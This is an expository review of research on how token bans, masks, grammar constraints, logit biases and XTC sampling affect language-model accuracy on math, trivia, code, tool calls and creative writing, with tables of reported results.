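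The severity of the mask depends on how strongly the model preferred the banned token. The injected surprisal of one forced choice is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the preferred token's original probability to its replacement's. If a token with a probability of 0.9 is replaced by one with 0.03, the ratio is 30 and the injected surprisal is about 4.9 bits. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.40, it is under 0.2 bits, and the model loses almost nothing. Kamijo and colleagues average this number over all the steps where the mask acted.

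Conditional retention measures the damage as the share of normally solved problems that a model still solves under the mask. If a model normally solves 400 problems and solves 100 of those under the mask, its conditional retention is 25%. Problems it solves only under the mask don't count, so a lucky guess on a problem the model normally fails can't raise the score.

Each prompt contained two solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step, and each answer could be up to 512 tokens long. Models with 7 to 12 billion parameters got 500 problems per benchmark, and most others got 100.

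### Math problems

The results are clearest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows conditional retention for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base, top 1 banned | Tuned, top 1 banned | Base, top 8 banned | Tuned, top 8 banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | under 8% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | under 8% | 16% |
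| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | under 8% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% | about 5% |

Even the mildest mask made the base models fail at least three quarters of the problems they could normally solve. The tuned Gemma model failed only a tenth under that mask, and it still solved about half with the top eight candidates banned at every word. Tuning made a large difference in three model families but almost none in Llama.

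The mask can miss numerals, so a model may often have been able to output its first choice of number but not of verb. Banning digits too would probably have lowered every figure in the table.

Answers also got longer, by about 40% on average at the mildest setting and by much more in some models at the strictest. Some of the losses at the strictest setting may have occurred because answers hit the 512-token limit before reaching a result. A higher limit didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, but Kamijo and colleagues don't report the same check for the other model families.

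### Larger models

Among the seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, larger models generally retained more. With only the top candidate banned, the base models retained 6% at 0.5 billion parameters, 11% at 1.5 billion, 23% at 3 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 59% at 32 billion. The exceptions were the 7-billion model, which retained only 8%, and the 72-billion model, which retained 39%.

The drop from 59% to 39% is probably too large to be chance, even with only 100 problems. It also appeared when Kamijo and colleagues repeated the test with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, although on a slightly different measure, the ratio of masked to unmasked accuracy. Their only explanation is that size alone doesn't guarantee stability. Because the result at 7 billion parameters is low, Qwen's gain from tuning in the table above (8% to 48%) might have been smaller at a neighboring size.

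Instruction tuning helped more in larger models. At 0.5 billion parameters, the tuned and base versions both retained 6%. At 32 billion, the tuned version retained 93% with one candidate banned and 74% with eight, while the base version retained 59% and 13%. The tuned 72-billion model retained 85%, slightly less than the 32-billion one, but with 100 problems that difference could easily be chance.

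### Does instruction tuning teach models to recover?

Kamijo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to rebuild a valid line of reasoning when it can't use its preferred words. Another possible explanation is that the mask had little effect on the tuned models because their second choices were nearly as probable as their first.

In Qwen, OLMo and Gemma, injected surprisal per forced choice was higher in the tuned models than in the base models, so the mask pushed the tuned models further from their original predictions. They still solved more problems, which rules out a smaller disturbance from the mask as the reason for their advantage. The higher surprisal fits other evidence that tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimates that tuning typically cuts the effective number of choices at each step by a factor of two to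 five, and by up to ten at the start of a reply.

This concentration may itself be what helps. A tuned model might have one strongly preferred way to solve a problem and return to it soon after a forced word, while a base model has many ways to continue, including bad ones. This idea fits Llama at 8 billion parameters, where tuning neither raised the injected surprisal nor improved retention. It doesn't fit Llama-3.1-70B, where masked accuracy rose from 36% of normal in the base model to 75% in the tuned one, even though tuning didn't raise the surprisal or sharpen the probabilities as it did in the other families.

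The Llama results therefore make the claim that tuning teaches recovery less general, without refuting it. Tuning didn't help the 8-billion-parameter Llama under the mask, and whatever helped the 70-billion-parameter one worked in some other way. Kamijo and colleagues think the difference lies in each company's training recipe. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) likewise found that how each stage of tuning affects a model's range of choices depends on the recipe and the model's size.

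The experiment can't separate recovery from the other effects of tuning. A tuned model has usually seen many worked solutions and practiced finishing an answer in the requested form. Either could raise retention, especially since many of Llama's failed answers never reached a final line. Comparing a model after each stage of its tuning would help, and OLMo-2 would suit this because its developers publish their data and recipes.

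*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests recovery more directly by putting a mistake into a model's reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model then continued. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for five of the seven models.

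| Model | Normal | After an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Chat training alone didn't make the smaller models good at noticing mistakes. The two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, did best, and QwQ beat a model twice its size. Kamijo and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so today's models may perform better under the mask than their results suggest.

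A forced synonym is much less harmful than a false number because it leaves the facts of the problem intact. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared the effects of several kinds of disturbance on 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT 5.2. A wrong equation reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60% and that of large models by far less. Redundant but correct sentences lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

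Kamijo and colleagues attribute the errors in masked answers partly to the answers' extra length. The test with redundant sentences suggests that length alone does little harm. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those sentences, so they were fluent, whereas a masked model has to continue from its own awkward wording.

### Trivia and multiple choice

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the models' scores declined more gradually as the mask got stricter. Kamijo and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of ordinary language, since a model can phrase the words before a name in many ways, and the scoring accepts several forms of each answer. Most trivia questions also need only one fact, whereas a math problem has several steps, and a poor word choice in one step can cause an error in the next.

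The losses on trivia were still large. At the mildest setting, the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B retained 53% and 45% of their correct answers. Instruction tuning made little difference to trivia in any model family, which suggests that its benefit in math is related to reasoning through several steps.

The mask blocks correct answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge survives. The answer to each question is a letter from A to D, which is a single token that begins a word. If the model's first choice is "B" and B is correct, the mask bans "B", and the model has to write something else and gets the question wrong. Accuracy fell toward the level of guessing at every model size, including 72 billion parameters.

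Stricter masks sometimes raised MMLU scores again. When eight candidates are banned, all four answer letters may be unavailable, so the model might write a few other words first and reach the right letter later. Kamijo and colleagues included MMLU partly to illustrate this problem, and they don't treat its scores as a measure of lost knowledge. The problem also matters for programs that expect one-word answers, because banning the right answer makes the model fail regardless of its knowledge.

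### How an ordinary ban list differs

These percentages don't show what happens when an operator bans a list of clichés. The Taboo mask depends on how the model ranks words at each step. It bans " total" when that is the first choice and allows it at the next step if another word ranks higher, so no word is banned throughout. A list of clichés bans the same words at every step but has no effect at most of them.

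Taboo interferes at almost every word, which few ordinary lists of banned words do. But at its mildest setting it always leaves the model's second choice, while a list that covers a word and all its synonyms may leave nothing suitable. A model could therefore pass the Taboo test and still fail at a sentence that requires a listed word.

The test also covered only English and only open models from 2024 and 2025, mostly with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't seem to explain the main result, because the pattern was similar at a temperature of 0.7. Masked accuracy there was 41% of normal for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 85% for the tuned one, and Llama-3.1-8B again gained nothing from tuning. Most of the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form. Compression changed accuracy by at most seven percentage points in 47 of 50 comparisons, but one Qwen model scored 44% compressed and 62%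 in full precision.

### Why programs fail almost completely

With the mask, every model scored zero on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got one program out of 102 right. Kamijo and colleagues expected this and used the benchmark as a control, because Python has no synonym for "def", which begins the definition of a function, or for "return", which gives back the function's result.

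*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) measured how highly models ranked the correct token at each step when reconstructing source code from compiled programs. The correct token ranked first 84.5% of the time and in the top five 95.6% of the time.

Suppose only one version of a program were correct and the mask removed the model's first choice at five of its tokens. If each correct token had a 15.5% chance of not being the first choice, the program would survive about once in 11,000 attempts. This is too pessimistic, because real tasks accept many different programs, but it shows why a few forced choices are enough to break a program.

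An ordinary list of banned English words would rarely affect such tokens. In programming, operators more often use masks to block invalid code, with mixed results.

### Blocking names that don't exist

Models sometimes call functions that don't exist. Melcer and colleagues built a detector for these invented names and tested the same blocking methods as in their experiment with forbidden vowels. They generated programs for BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python tasks, using the 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open model for code. The table gives results for the larger version.

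| Method | Solved, affected tasks | Free of undefined-name errors, affected tasks | Solved, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 21.4% | 83.1% | 30.6% |
| Mask | 22.1% | 93.0% | 30.8% |
| Partial backtracking | 25.9% | 97.6% | 31.6% |
| Starting again | 26.1% | 97.6% | 31.6% |

Blocking changed at least one of the model's five programs on 233 tasks, about a fifth of the total. On these affected tasks, the mask prevented more than half of the undefined-name errors but raised the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point. Backtracking raised it by 4.5 points and needed only 8% more model calls per token than unrestricted writing. The smaller model showed the same pattern, solving 11.9% without restriction, 12.4% with the mask and 14.5% with backtracking.

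An example from *AdapTrack* (2025) shows why replacing an invented name may not fix the program. The model is completing a function called matrix_rank with PyTorch, a widely used library, and the mask allows only names that exist there. The model can still write "matrix", since some real names start that way, and it ends up with matrix_power, which it gave a probability of 0.20% without the mask. The resulting program is wrong because matrix_power multiplies a matrix by itself instead of finding its rank.

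With the mask, the model has to finish the name it started, as in the earlier "mortg" example, whereas backtracking can remove "matrix" as well.

### When the mask forbids correct code

A mask for code can also block correct code. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a mask that enforces the type rules of TypeScript, a programming language that checks what kind of data each function receives. They ran six open models with and without the mask on two benchmarks, at three temperatures, with ten runs each.

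The unrestricted models solved more problems in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. Gemma-2-2B solved 35.7% without the mask and 32.0% with it.

This happened because the mask checks code from left to right and rejects calls to functions defined further down, which TypeScript allows. In one problem about palindromes, the unrestricted model called isPalindrome and defined it afterwards. The mask accepted "is" but blocked the rest of the name, so the model wrote isNaN, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The finished program passed the type check but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same forced choice sent the model into a loop that lasted until it ran out of time or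 tokens.

Without the mask, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the mask's checker would have rejected 982 of them (23%). When the model solved a problem both with and without the mask, it assigned the two programs about equal probability. The mask therefore seems to do harm mainly on problems where it blocked something the model needed.

Training the models to write programs that pass the checker reduced the problem. Qwen's score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the mask. Gemma's scores with and without the mask became nearly equal, but mainly because its score without the mask fell. The training rewarded any program that passed the checker, including useless ones.

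Biagiola and colleagues then tested the effect of individual bans in TOML, a simple format for settings files in which a typical line is "port = 80". They started with a mask that allowed everything in the official grammar and added one ban at a time. Only the ban on comments limits what a file can express. The table shows how often three models produced exactly the right document, over 100 tasks with ten runs each.

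| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar, no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar, no dotted names | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| Full grammar, no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Full grammar, no space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal, because about 40% of the documents that model wrote without restrictions contained errors. The grammar made no difference to the largest model, which almost never made such errors. Forbidding comments harmed none of the models, probably because a settings file rarely needs comments.

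Banning the space before the equals sign was disastrous for the largest model, though a person would barely notice the change. The space appears on nearly every line, and a model trained on neatly formatted files presumably gives it almost all the probability. A rule that looks trivial can therefore have a very high banned mass.

The fall from 62.5% to 1.9% exaggerates the damage to the writing itself. With the mask, the model ran past a 60-second limit in 86.5% of attempts, compared with 8.3% without it. Some of the unfinished documents might have been correct with more time.

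The largest and smallest models did better when Biagiola and colleagues banned all the optional spaces than when they banned only this one, perhaps because "port=80" is a more familiar style than "port= 80". Qwen-2.5-32B did better with the single ban, so familiarity can't explain every case.

### When a mask can't lower accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that masks don't deserve their reputation for harming models. Earlier comparisons often changed the prompt or the answer format along with the mask. Nguyen and colleagues kept both the same and found that eleven open models did as well or better with the mask as without it. For example, a mask on the final answer raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% on a puzzle where the model has to give the last letters of several names.

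They also prove that a mask can't make a correct answer less likely if it allows every token of that answer and doesn't change the reasoning before it. For the same reason, banning the letter "e" was certain to improve GPT-2's score on books written without it.

The condition fails in the cases above, where both masks removed right answers along with wrong ones. The TypeScript mask blocked `isPalindrome`, which was part of the correct program, and the grammar in the earlier Mixtral test excluded many of the correct strings.

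The proof also doesn't cover a mask on the reasoning itself, which is where Taboo acts. Nguyen and colleagues consider that case separately and conclude that the mask can help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning it leaves available.

### Losing the ability to call a tool

Many AI systems let a model call tools, such as a web search, by writing a request in a special format. The surrounding program then carries out the request. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that a mask enforcing JSON can make tool calls impossible.

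Six open-weight models were given business tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. Every model called a tool in every session without the JSON mask, and none ever did with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, called tools in both cases.

The model couldn't begin a tool call because Qwen models open each one with a tag in angle brackets, and the mask blocked "<" at every stage of the JSON. The settings that require a tool call made no difference. Neither did further training on up to 6,000 examples, because training changes the logits and the mask overrides them afterwards.

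The models still had to fill in the JSON, and some of the results were misleading. One wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" where the findings belonged. Others left fields empty, or wrote that a search was needed but didn't run one. A program that checked only whether the JSON was valid would have accepted all of these answers.

The mask is enough to explain the missing calls, at least for the Qwen models whose format Li and colleagues traced. They also suggest that the models may give priority to the format over the tool. They saw the same behavior in two different programs for running models and take this as a sign that it comes from the models. But both programs enforce JSON by masking tokens, so the mask could have caused the behavior in both.

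The fix was to run the model twice, first with tools and no mask, then with the mask and the tool results in the prompt. Tool use went from 0% back to 100%, and the final answers remained valid JSON. This requires an extra call to the model and a longer prompt.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a less extreme case than removing an option completely, using a mask that left the right option available. The model had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool fitted, and the mask allowed only those eleven answers. Lee tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in English and Korean, with 200 questions that needed a tool and 200 that didn't.

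The mask made the models better at picking a tool but often worse at declining to pick one. Compared with unrestricted output, it lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and didn't clearly raise it in any. Part of that change came from limiting the answer to one line. But when Lee added the mask to answers that were already limited in length, the smallest model's correct "None" answers in English still fell from 59.0% to 35.5%, while its correct tool choices rose from 16.5% to 43.0%. In Korean, the mask raised both.

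Lee also compared the banned mass at the first token of each answer with the harm done to that answer. Up to a banned mass of about 0.48 (margin of error 0.32 to 0.52), the amount of probability removed didn't predict the harm, but above that point the harm rose steeply. The models were small and the answers only a line long, so the threshold may be quite different for prose.

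## Bans that do little harm, and some that help

The most damaging bans in earlier sections removed most of the probability at a step and left no good replacement. If either condition is missing, a ban may do little harm. The ban on comments in TOML files didn't lower any model's score, probably because the models rarely had a reason to write comments. A ban can even help when a model uses the banned tokens too much.

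### Banning "Wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" before they check a step or try another approach. Muennighoff and colleagues added "Wait" to make a model reason for longer, so blocking such words is an obvious way to shorten its reasoning. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) masked 15 words that appeared often in 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME problems.

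*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the logits of eight such words and phrases, including "maybe", "however" and "but". On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy stayed about the same at every level, and responses became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter.

These words can have a high probability, as the same paper shows for "wait." Banning them probably does little harm because they have good substitutes. They usually open a new step, which can begin in many other ways, and they contain no facts from the problem. A model that can't write "Wait" can write "Checking this again" or go straight to the next calculation.

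In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested a longer list of about 30 words, which also included "I", "We" and "Let", on two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They either masked these words or told the model in the prompt to write formally and avoid them. The table shows how often the first answer was correct.

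| Benchmark | 1.5B, no ban | 1.5B, mask | 1.5B, prompt | 7B, no ban | 7B, mask | 7B, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | 7.7% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 38.7% | 41.5% | 32.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 15.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 21.6% | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 78.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 87.7% |

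With the mask, the larger model did slightly better on three benchmarks and slightly worse on GSM8K. The smaller model lost a few points on both sets of math problems. Given 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the larger model solved 58.8% with the mask and 48.1% without it, a difference of only about three problems.

Some of the gains may come from the length limit. Yu and colleagues cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. A mask that shortens the reasoning lets more answers finish within the limit, so accuracy can rise even if the reasoning is no better. The smaller model's unmasked score on MMLU-Pro also suggests that many answers never finished, since most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%.

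The mask removed the words, but the models mostly kept checking their reasoning. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each answer verified or reconsidered its own reasoning. On GSM8K, almost none of the larger model's answers stopped doing so under the mask. In one example, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. When the prompt forbade the words instead, many GSM8K answers no longer contained any checks, yet on MMLU-Pro some of the forbidden words, including "wait", appeared more often than before.

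Yu and colleagues also masked ordinary words that were about as frequent as the reflection words. This control is the closest in their study to a normal ban list. For the larger model on BIG-Bench Hard, the list contained about 30 words, including "that", "which", "from", "when" and "then". The model scored 64.9% with these words masked and 63.7% without a ban. Similar lists lowered its score by 1.1 points on AIME and 2.8 on GSM8K.

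These losses are far smaller than those under the Taboo mask, even though the list contains some of the most common words in English. A fixed list doesn't affect most steps, and a sentence with "that" or "which" can usually be reworded to avoid the word. However, the scores cover only the final answers, so the sentences may have become clumsier without lowering the scores.

### Waiting until the answer has settled

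A model sometimes needs to reconsider its answer, so a more cautious approach is to block the reflection words only once the answer has stopped changing. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by collecting a trial answer after each reasoning step. A program copies the text so far, adds a phrase such as "The final answer is", and lets the model complete it. The program then discards the copy, so the trial doesn't affect the real reasoning. CALM starts to suppress "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" once four trial answers in a row agree, but no earlier than the tenth step.

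The program could instead stop the model at that point, but the final answers would be less accurate. In a preliminary test with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, Liu and colleagues looked at 633 olympiad problems on which four trial answers had agreed. Those answers were correct 46.0% of the time, but when the model continued, its accuracy rose to 56.4%. When it continued with the three words masked, it reached about the same accuracy and wrote 19.9% fewer tokens after the trial answers agreed.

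CALM has two versions. The hard one bans the three words outright. The soft one subtracts an amount that grows each time the model uses one of them:

penalty = 10 × (1 − ρᶜ),

where *c* is the number of times the words have appeared since the agreement and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.98, which gave the best results, the penalty is 0.2 points after one use, 1.8 after ten and 6.4 after fifty. The first "Wait" is therefore free, while a long run of them becomes steadily less likely.

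The table gives averages over five sets of math and science problems. The limit was 32,768 tokens, eight times the limit Yu and colleagues used.

| Model | Accuracy, no mask | Soft | Hard | Tokens, no mask | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 8,254 | 6,518 | 6,192 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.1% | 7,075 | 6,062 | 5,758 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.2% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 6,968 | 5,745 | 5,465 |
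| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 7,915 | 6,460 | 6,243 |

The hard ban saved more tokens with every model, between 18.6% and 25.0%, and neither ban was consistently more accurate. A soft ban is useful mainly because it lets a banned token through when no other token fits. In these tests another token nearly always fitted, so the hard ban did no extra harm.

The saving in tokens is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Nearly all of the hard version's 1.1-point gain on the 7-billion-parameter model comes from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Over three runs, the model got five more of its 90 attempts right. Accuracy also fluctuated as Liu and colleagues varied ρ in the soft version, falling to 61.9% at 0.95 and rising to 67.1% at 0.98, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

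The trial answers may matter less than which words are banned. Liu and colleagues varied how many answers had to agree before the mask started, from one to six. When one is enough, the condition is always met and the mask starts at the tenth step. Yet accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points across the six settings, and the worst was within half a point of the unmasked model.

The choice of which words to mask made a clearer difference. On MATH500, the 7-billion model scored 92.3% with 3,847 tokens per answer when nothing was masked. Masking the three reflection words cut the answers to 2,843 tokens without changing accuracy. When Liu and colleagues also masked "So", "But", "Therefore", "However" and "Maybe", accuracy fell to 90.1% and the answers grew to 3,316 tokens.

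Words like "Therefore" and "But" connect one step to the next, and blocking all of them at once also removes many of the obvious substitutes for each. Blocking "Therefore" alone made the answers 4% longer. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can keep repeating itself when it can't write the word that would start the next step, although an effect this small could be due to chance.

### Learning the biases from correct answers

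People usually write ban lists by hand, choosing words they dislike or think unhelpful. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead calculated a bias for every token from the model's own results. They added the same biases at every step, without changing the model itself.

To find the biases, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve practice problems and checked its final answers. They picked random positions in each solution and looked at the token there. If the solution was correct, the token earned a credit of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given it at that position. If the solution was wrong, it earned nothing. Dividing by *p* stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. With *Z* as a token's average credit over all the sampled positions, its bias is

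log(α + Z) − c,

where α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for tokens with no credit, and *c* makes the biases average zero.

The model's score on MATH, a set of contest problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1% over 5,000 questions. The gain is small but probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the model went from 10 correct answers to 13. The fine-tuned model got 14 correct.

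Cohen and colleagues then measured how the biases changed the probability of each token the model generated in test runs. On average, 137 tokens became more likely and 5,602 became less likely. No token was banned, and nearly two thirds of those that became less likely lost less than a tenth of their probability. The token that lost the most kept about 3% of its original probability.

Even these losses are mostly indirect. The most negative bias in the set is −0.00025, far too small to have a visible effect. The set raises a few tokens substantially, and the others lose probability because probabilities must sum to one. A ban list does almost the reverse, removing some tokens and making all the rest more likely. The increases here go to tokens that often appear in correct solutions, so low-probability tokens don't become more likely just because a better token is missing.

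The biases differ from those a person would probably have written. The tokens they favor include digits, "Compute" and the marker that ends the text. The tokens they discourage include " Question", " Lesson", " Moreover" and first names such as " Alice", but also " Equation", which few people would try to discourage in a math solution. Cohen and colleagues explain that the discouraged tokens often introduced a new exercise, a lecture or an unnecessary detour. They think the biases help the model set out its answer and stop, but don't improve the mathematics.

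A second set of learned biases favors short answers. It cut the average length of Llama's MATH solutions from 941 tokens to 864, but hardly changed the length of Qwen3-4B's. Because a fixed bias applies everywhere, it discourages necessary explanations as well as useless ones, and strong settings made the model stop too early and lowered its accuracy.

### Removing the likeliest words on purpose

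Exclude Top Choices, or XTC, is a sampling rule that bans a model's most likely tokens to make fiction less predictable. The developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, using the name p-e-w, proposed it in a public code contribution, *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* (p-e-w, 2024). Weidmann argued that clichés are usually the most likely continuation, so a program can remove them without a list of clichés. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues later published a full evaluation in *XTC* (2026). Two of the co-authors, Roush and Basu, had also worked on the 2022 paper that warned about filtered vocabularies.

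XTC has two settings, a threshold τ and a probability ρ. At each step, it finds every token with a probability of at least τ. If there are fewer than two, it does nothing. Otherwise, with probability ρ, it bans all of these tokens except the least likely one. It doesn't ban tokens below τ, and the softmax rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

In an example from the original discussion, the phrase "shivers down her" is followed by " spine" with a probability of 79% and " back" with 12%. With τ at 0.1, both qualify, so when XTC acts it bans " spine" and keeps " back". We assume that the other 9% is spread over many tokens with less than 1.5% each. The last column of the table adds min-p at 0.02, which removes all of them.

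| Next token | No XTC | XTC acts, no filter | XTC acts after min-p at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " spine" | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| " back" | 12% | 57% | 100% |
| Everything else | 9% | 43% | 0% |

The rule guarantees that a plausible token remains available, but the model may still draw an unlikely one. Without a filter, it would do so 43% of the time, so p-e-w recommends running XTC after filters such as min-p. Applying an ordinary ban after a filter can leave no tokens at all, as in the earlier "Once upon a" example, but XTC always keeps one of the tokens above the threshold.

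The threshold also limits the banned mass. The token that XTC keeps has a probability of at least τ, so the banned tokens hold at most 1 − τ. At a threshold of 0.1, no remaining token can become more than ten times as likely. Fixed ban lists and the Taboo mask have no such limit, and the Taboo mask removes the top choice even when the next one is very unlikely. XTC removes no tokens after "2 + 2 =", where only "4" is plausible.

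XTC's weakness is that a plausible token can still be wrong. Another developer, LostRuins, pointed out that a candidate at 85% might be the right answer and one at 11% a wrong one. p-e-w replied to a similar objection that a model that goes off course after a 10% token could do so without XTC. That is true, but XTC makes the model pick such tokens much more often. With ρ at 0.5 and no filter, the 11% token would appear about 42% of the time.

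One user who tried XTC on a 123-billion-parameter model reported illogical sentences such as "He got out of the car and drove off." Others got long blocks of text with no paragraph breaks, probably because XTC had removed the newline or the token that ends the reply. Weidmann, who had proposed XTC for the program text-generation-webui, hadn't seen this in thousands of messages from smaller models and opposed exempting the two tokens. The program's maintainer exempted them anyway.

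Weidmann and colleagues tested story writing with Gemma 3 27B, with τ at 0.1 and ρ at 1 so XTC acted whenever it could. Human raters compared answers to 100 prompts with and without XTC. They judged the XTC version more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary version more creative in 21.0%, with the rest tied. They rated the XTC version's general quality as equal or better in 84.4%. On a separate set of 24 creative prompts, XTC reduced the share of repeated three-token runs from 8.2% to 4.9%. This fits the earlier finding that forcing a different token can prevent a loop.

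Tasks with one right answer tolerate only much lower values of ρ. Failures became noticeably more common when ρ exceeded 0.15 for code and 0.20 for extracting data into a fixed format. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.2% normally and 79.5% with ρ at 0.5. Raising the temperature enough to give similar variety reduced the score to 72.4%. But the instruction test went only up to 0.5, and the human raters judged stories written with ρ at 1, so the setting they preferred may lower the score further.

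### Asking for the ban in the prompt

An operator can also list the forbidden words in the prompt instead of masking them. The model then sees the rule before it starts writing, so it can choose a sentence that avoids them, but it can also break the rule. Good results with a prompt therefore don't show that a model would do well under a mask.

*Don't Say It!* compared the two in its Italian version of Taboo. Without any rule, only 25% to 34% of the descriptions avoided the forbidden words and related words. The table shows how many descriptions obeyed all the game's rules when the researchers put the forbidden words in the prompt, masked them from the start, or let the model backtrack after writing one.

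| Model | Prompt | Mask | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The prompt worked best for the reasoning model, which could plan its description before writing it. Nearly all the failures under the mask and backtracking occurred because the model wrote the secret word it was supposed to describe, which wasn't on the forbidden list. Blocking the closest related words may have made the secret word one of the most likely tokens left.

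The researchers also tested whether a model could guess the secret word from the description, counting a success if the word's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely. When Gemma both wrote the descriptions and guessed, it succeeded on 17.0% of cards with backtracking and 11.3% with the prompt. GPT-OSS guessed fewer words but showed the same difference. The researchers suggest that instructions make a model too cautious, so it gives too little information, while blocking a word forces it to find a precise paraphrase. The gap for Gemma is only about 11 cards out of 194.

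A prompt that bans words may also reduce only the words it names. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied AI companions whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer than in other texts by the same characters, which the instructions didn't cover. The two sets of texts also had different purposes, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop. The companions still used other sensory words about twice as often as the people they talked to.

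## Suppressing long lists of words without breaking the text

Lists of clichés can run to thousands of entries, and banning all of them token by token seriously damages the model's output. Paech and colleagues measured this on Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries.

The lists came from the model's own writing. The model answered 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit, and a program compared how often each word and phrase appeared in those answers and in human writing. The name "Elara", for example, was about 85,000 times as common in the model's stories as in human writing. In the settings published for the 2,000-entry list, half the entries are single words and half are phrases of two or three words, not counting small words such as "a" and "the".

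The model then wrote 1,000 stories under each condition, and GPT-5 scored them on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Without a ban, the stories averaged 67.8 out of 100. With a logit bias of −100 on the 8,000-entry list, the average fell to 28, reflecting the repetition, misspellings and incoherence mentioned earlier. Paech and colleagues consider this kind of ban unusable even at 2,000 entries. No human raters checked the scores, but a fall of about 40 points is probably too large to be a quirk of GPT-5's scoring.

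The length of the list may not be the only cause. According to Paech and colleagues, a token ban acts on the first token of a banned phrase, so it has to ban " took" to block "took a deep breath". Other phrases that many models overuse begin with "said", "could", "one" and "something". A list of a thousand phrases can therefore remove many of the most common words in English, and at many steps the banned tokens hold a large share of the probability. A list of 8,000 rare words would probably do less harm, but Paech and colleagues didn't test one.

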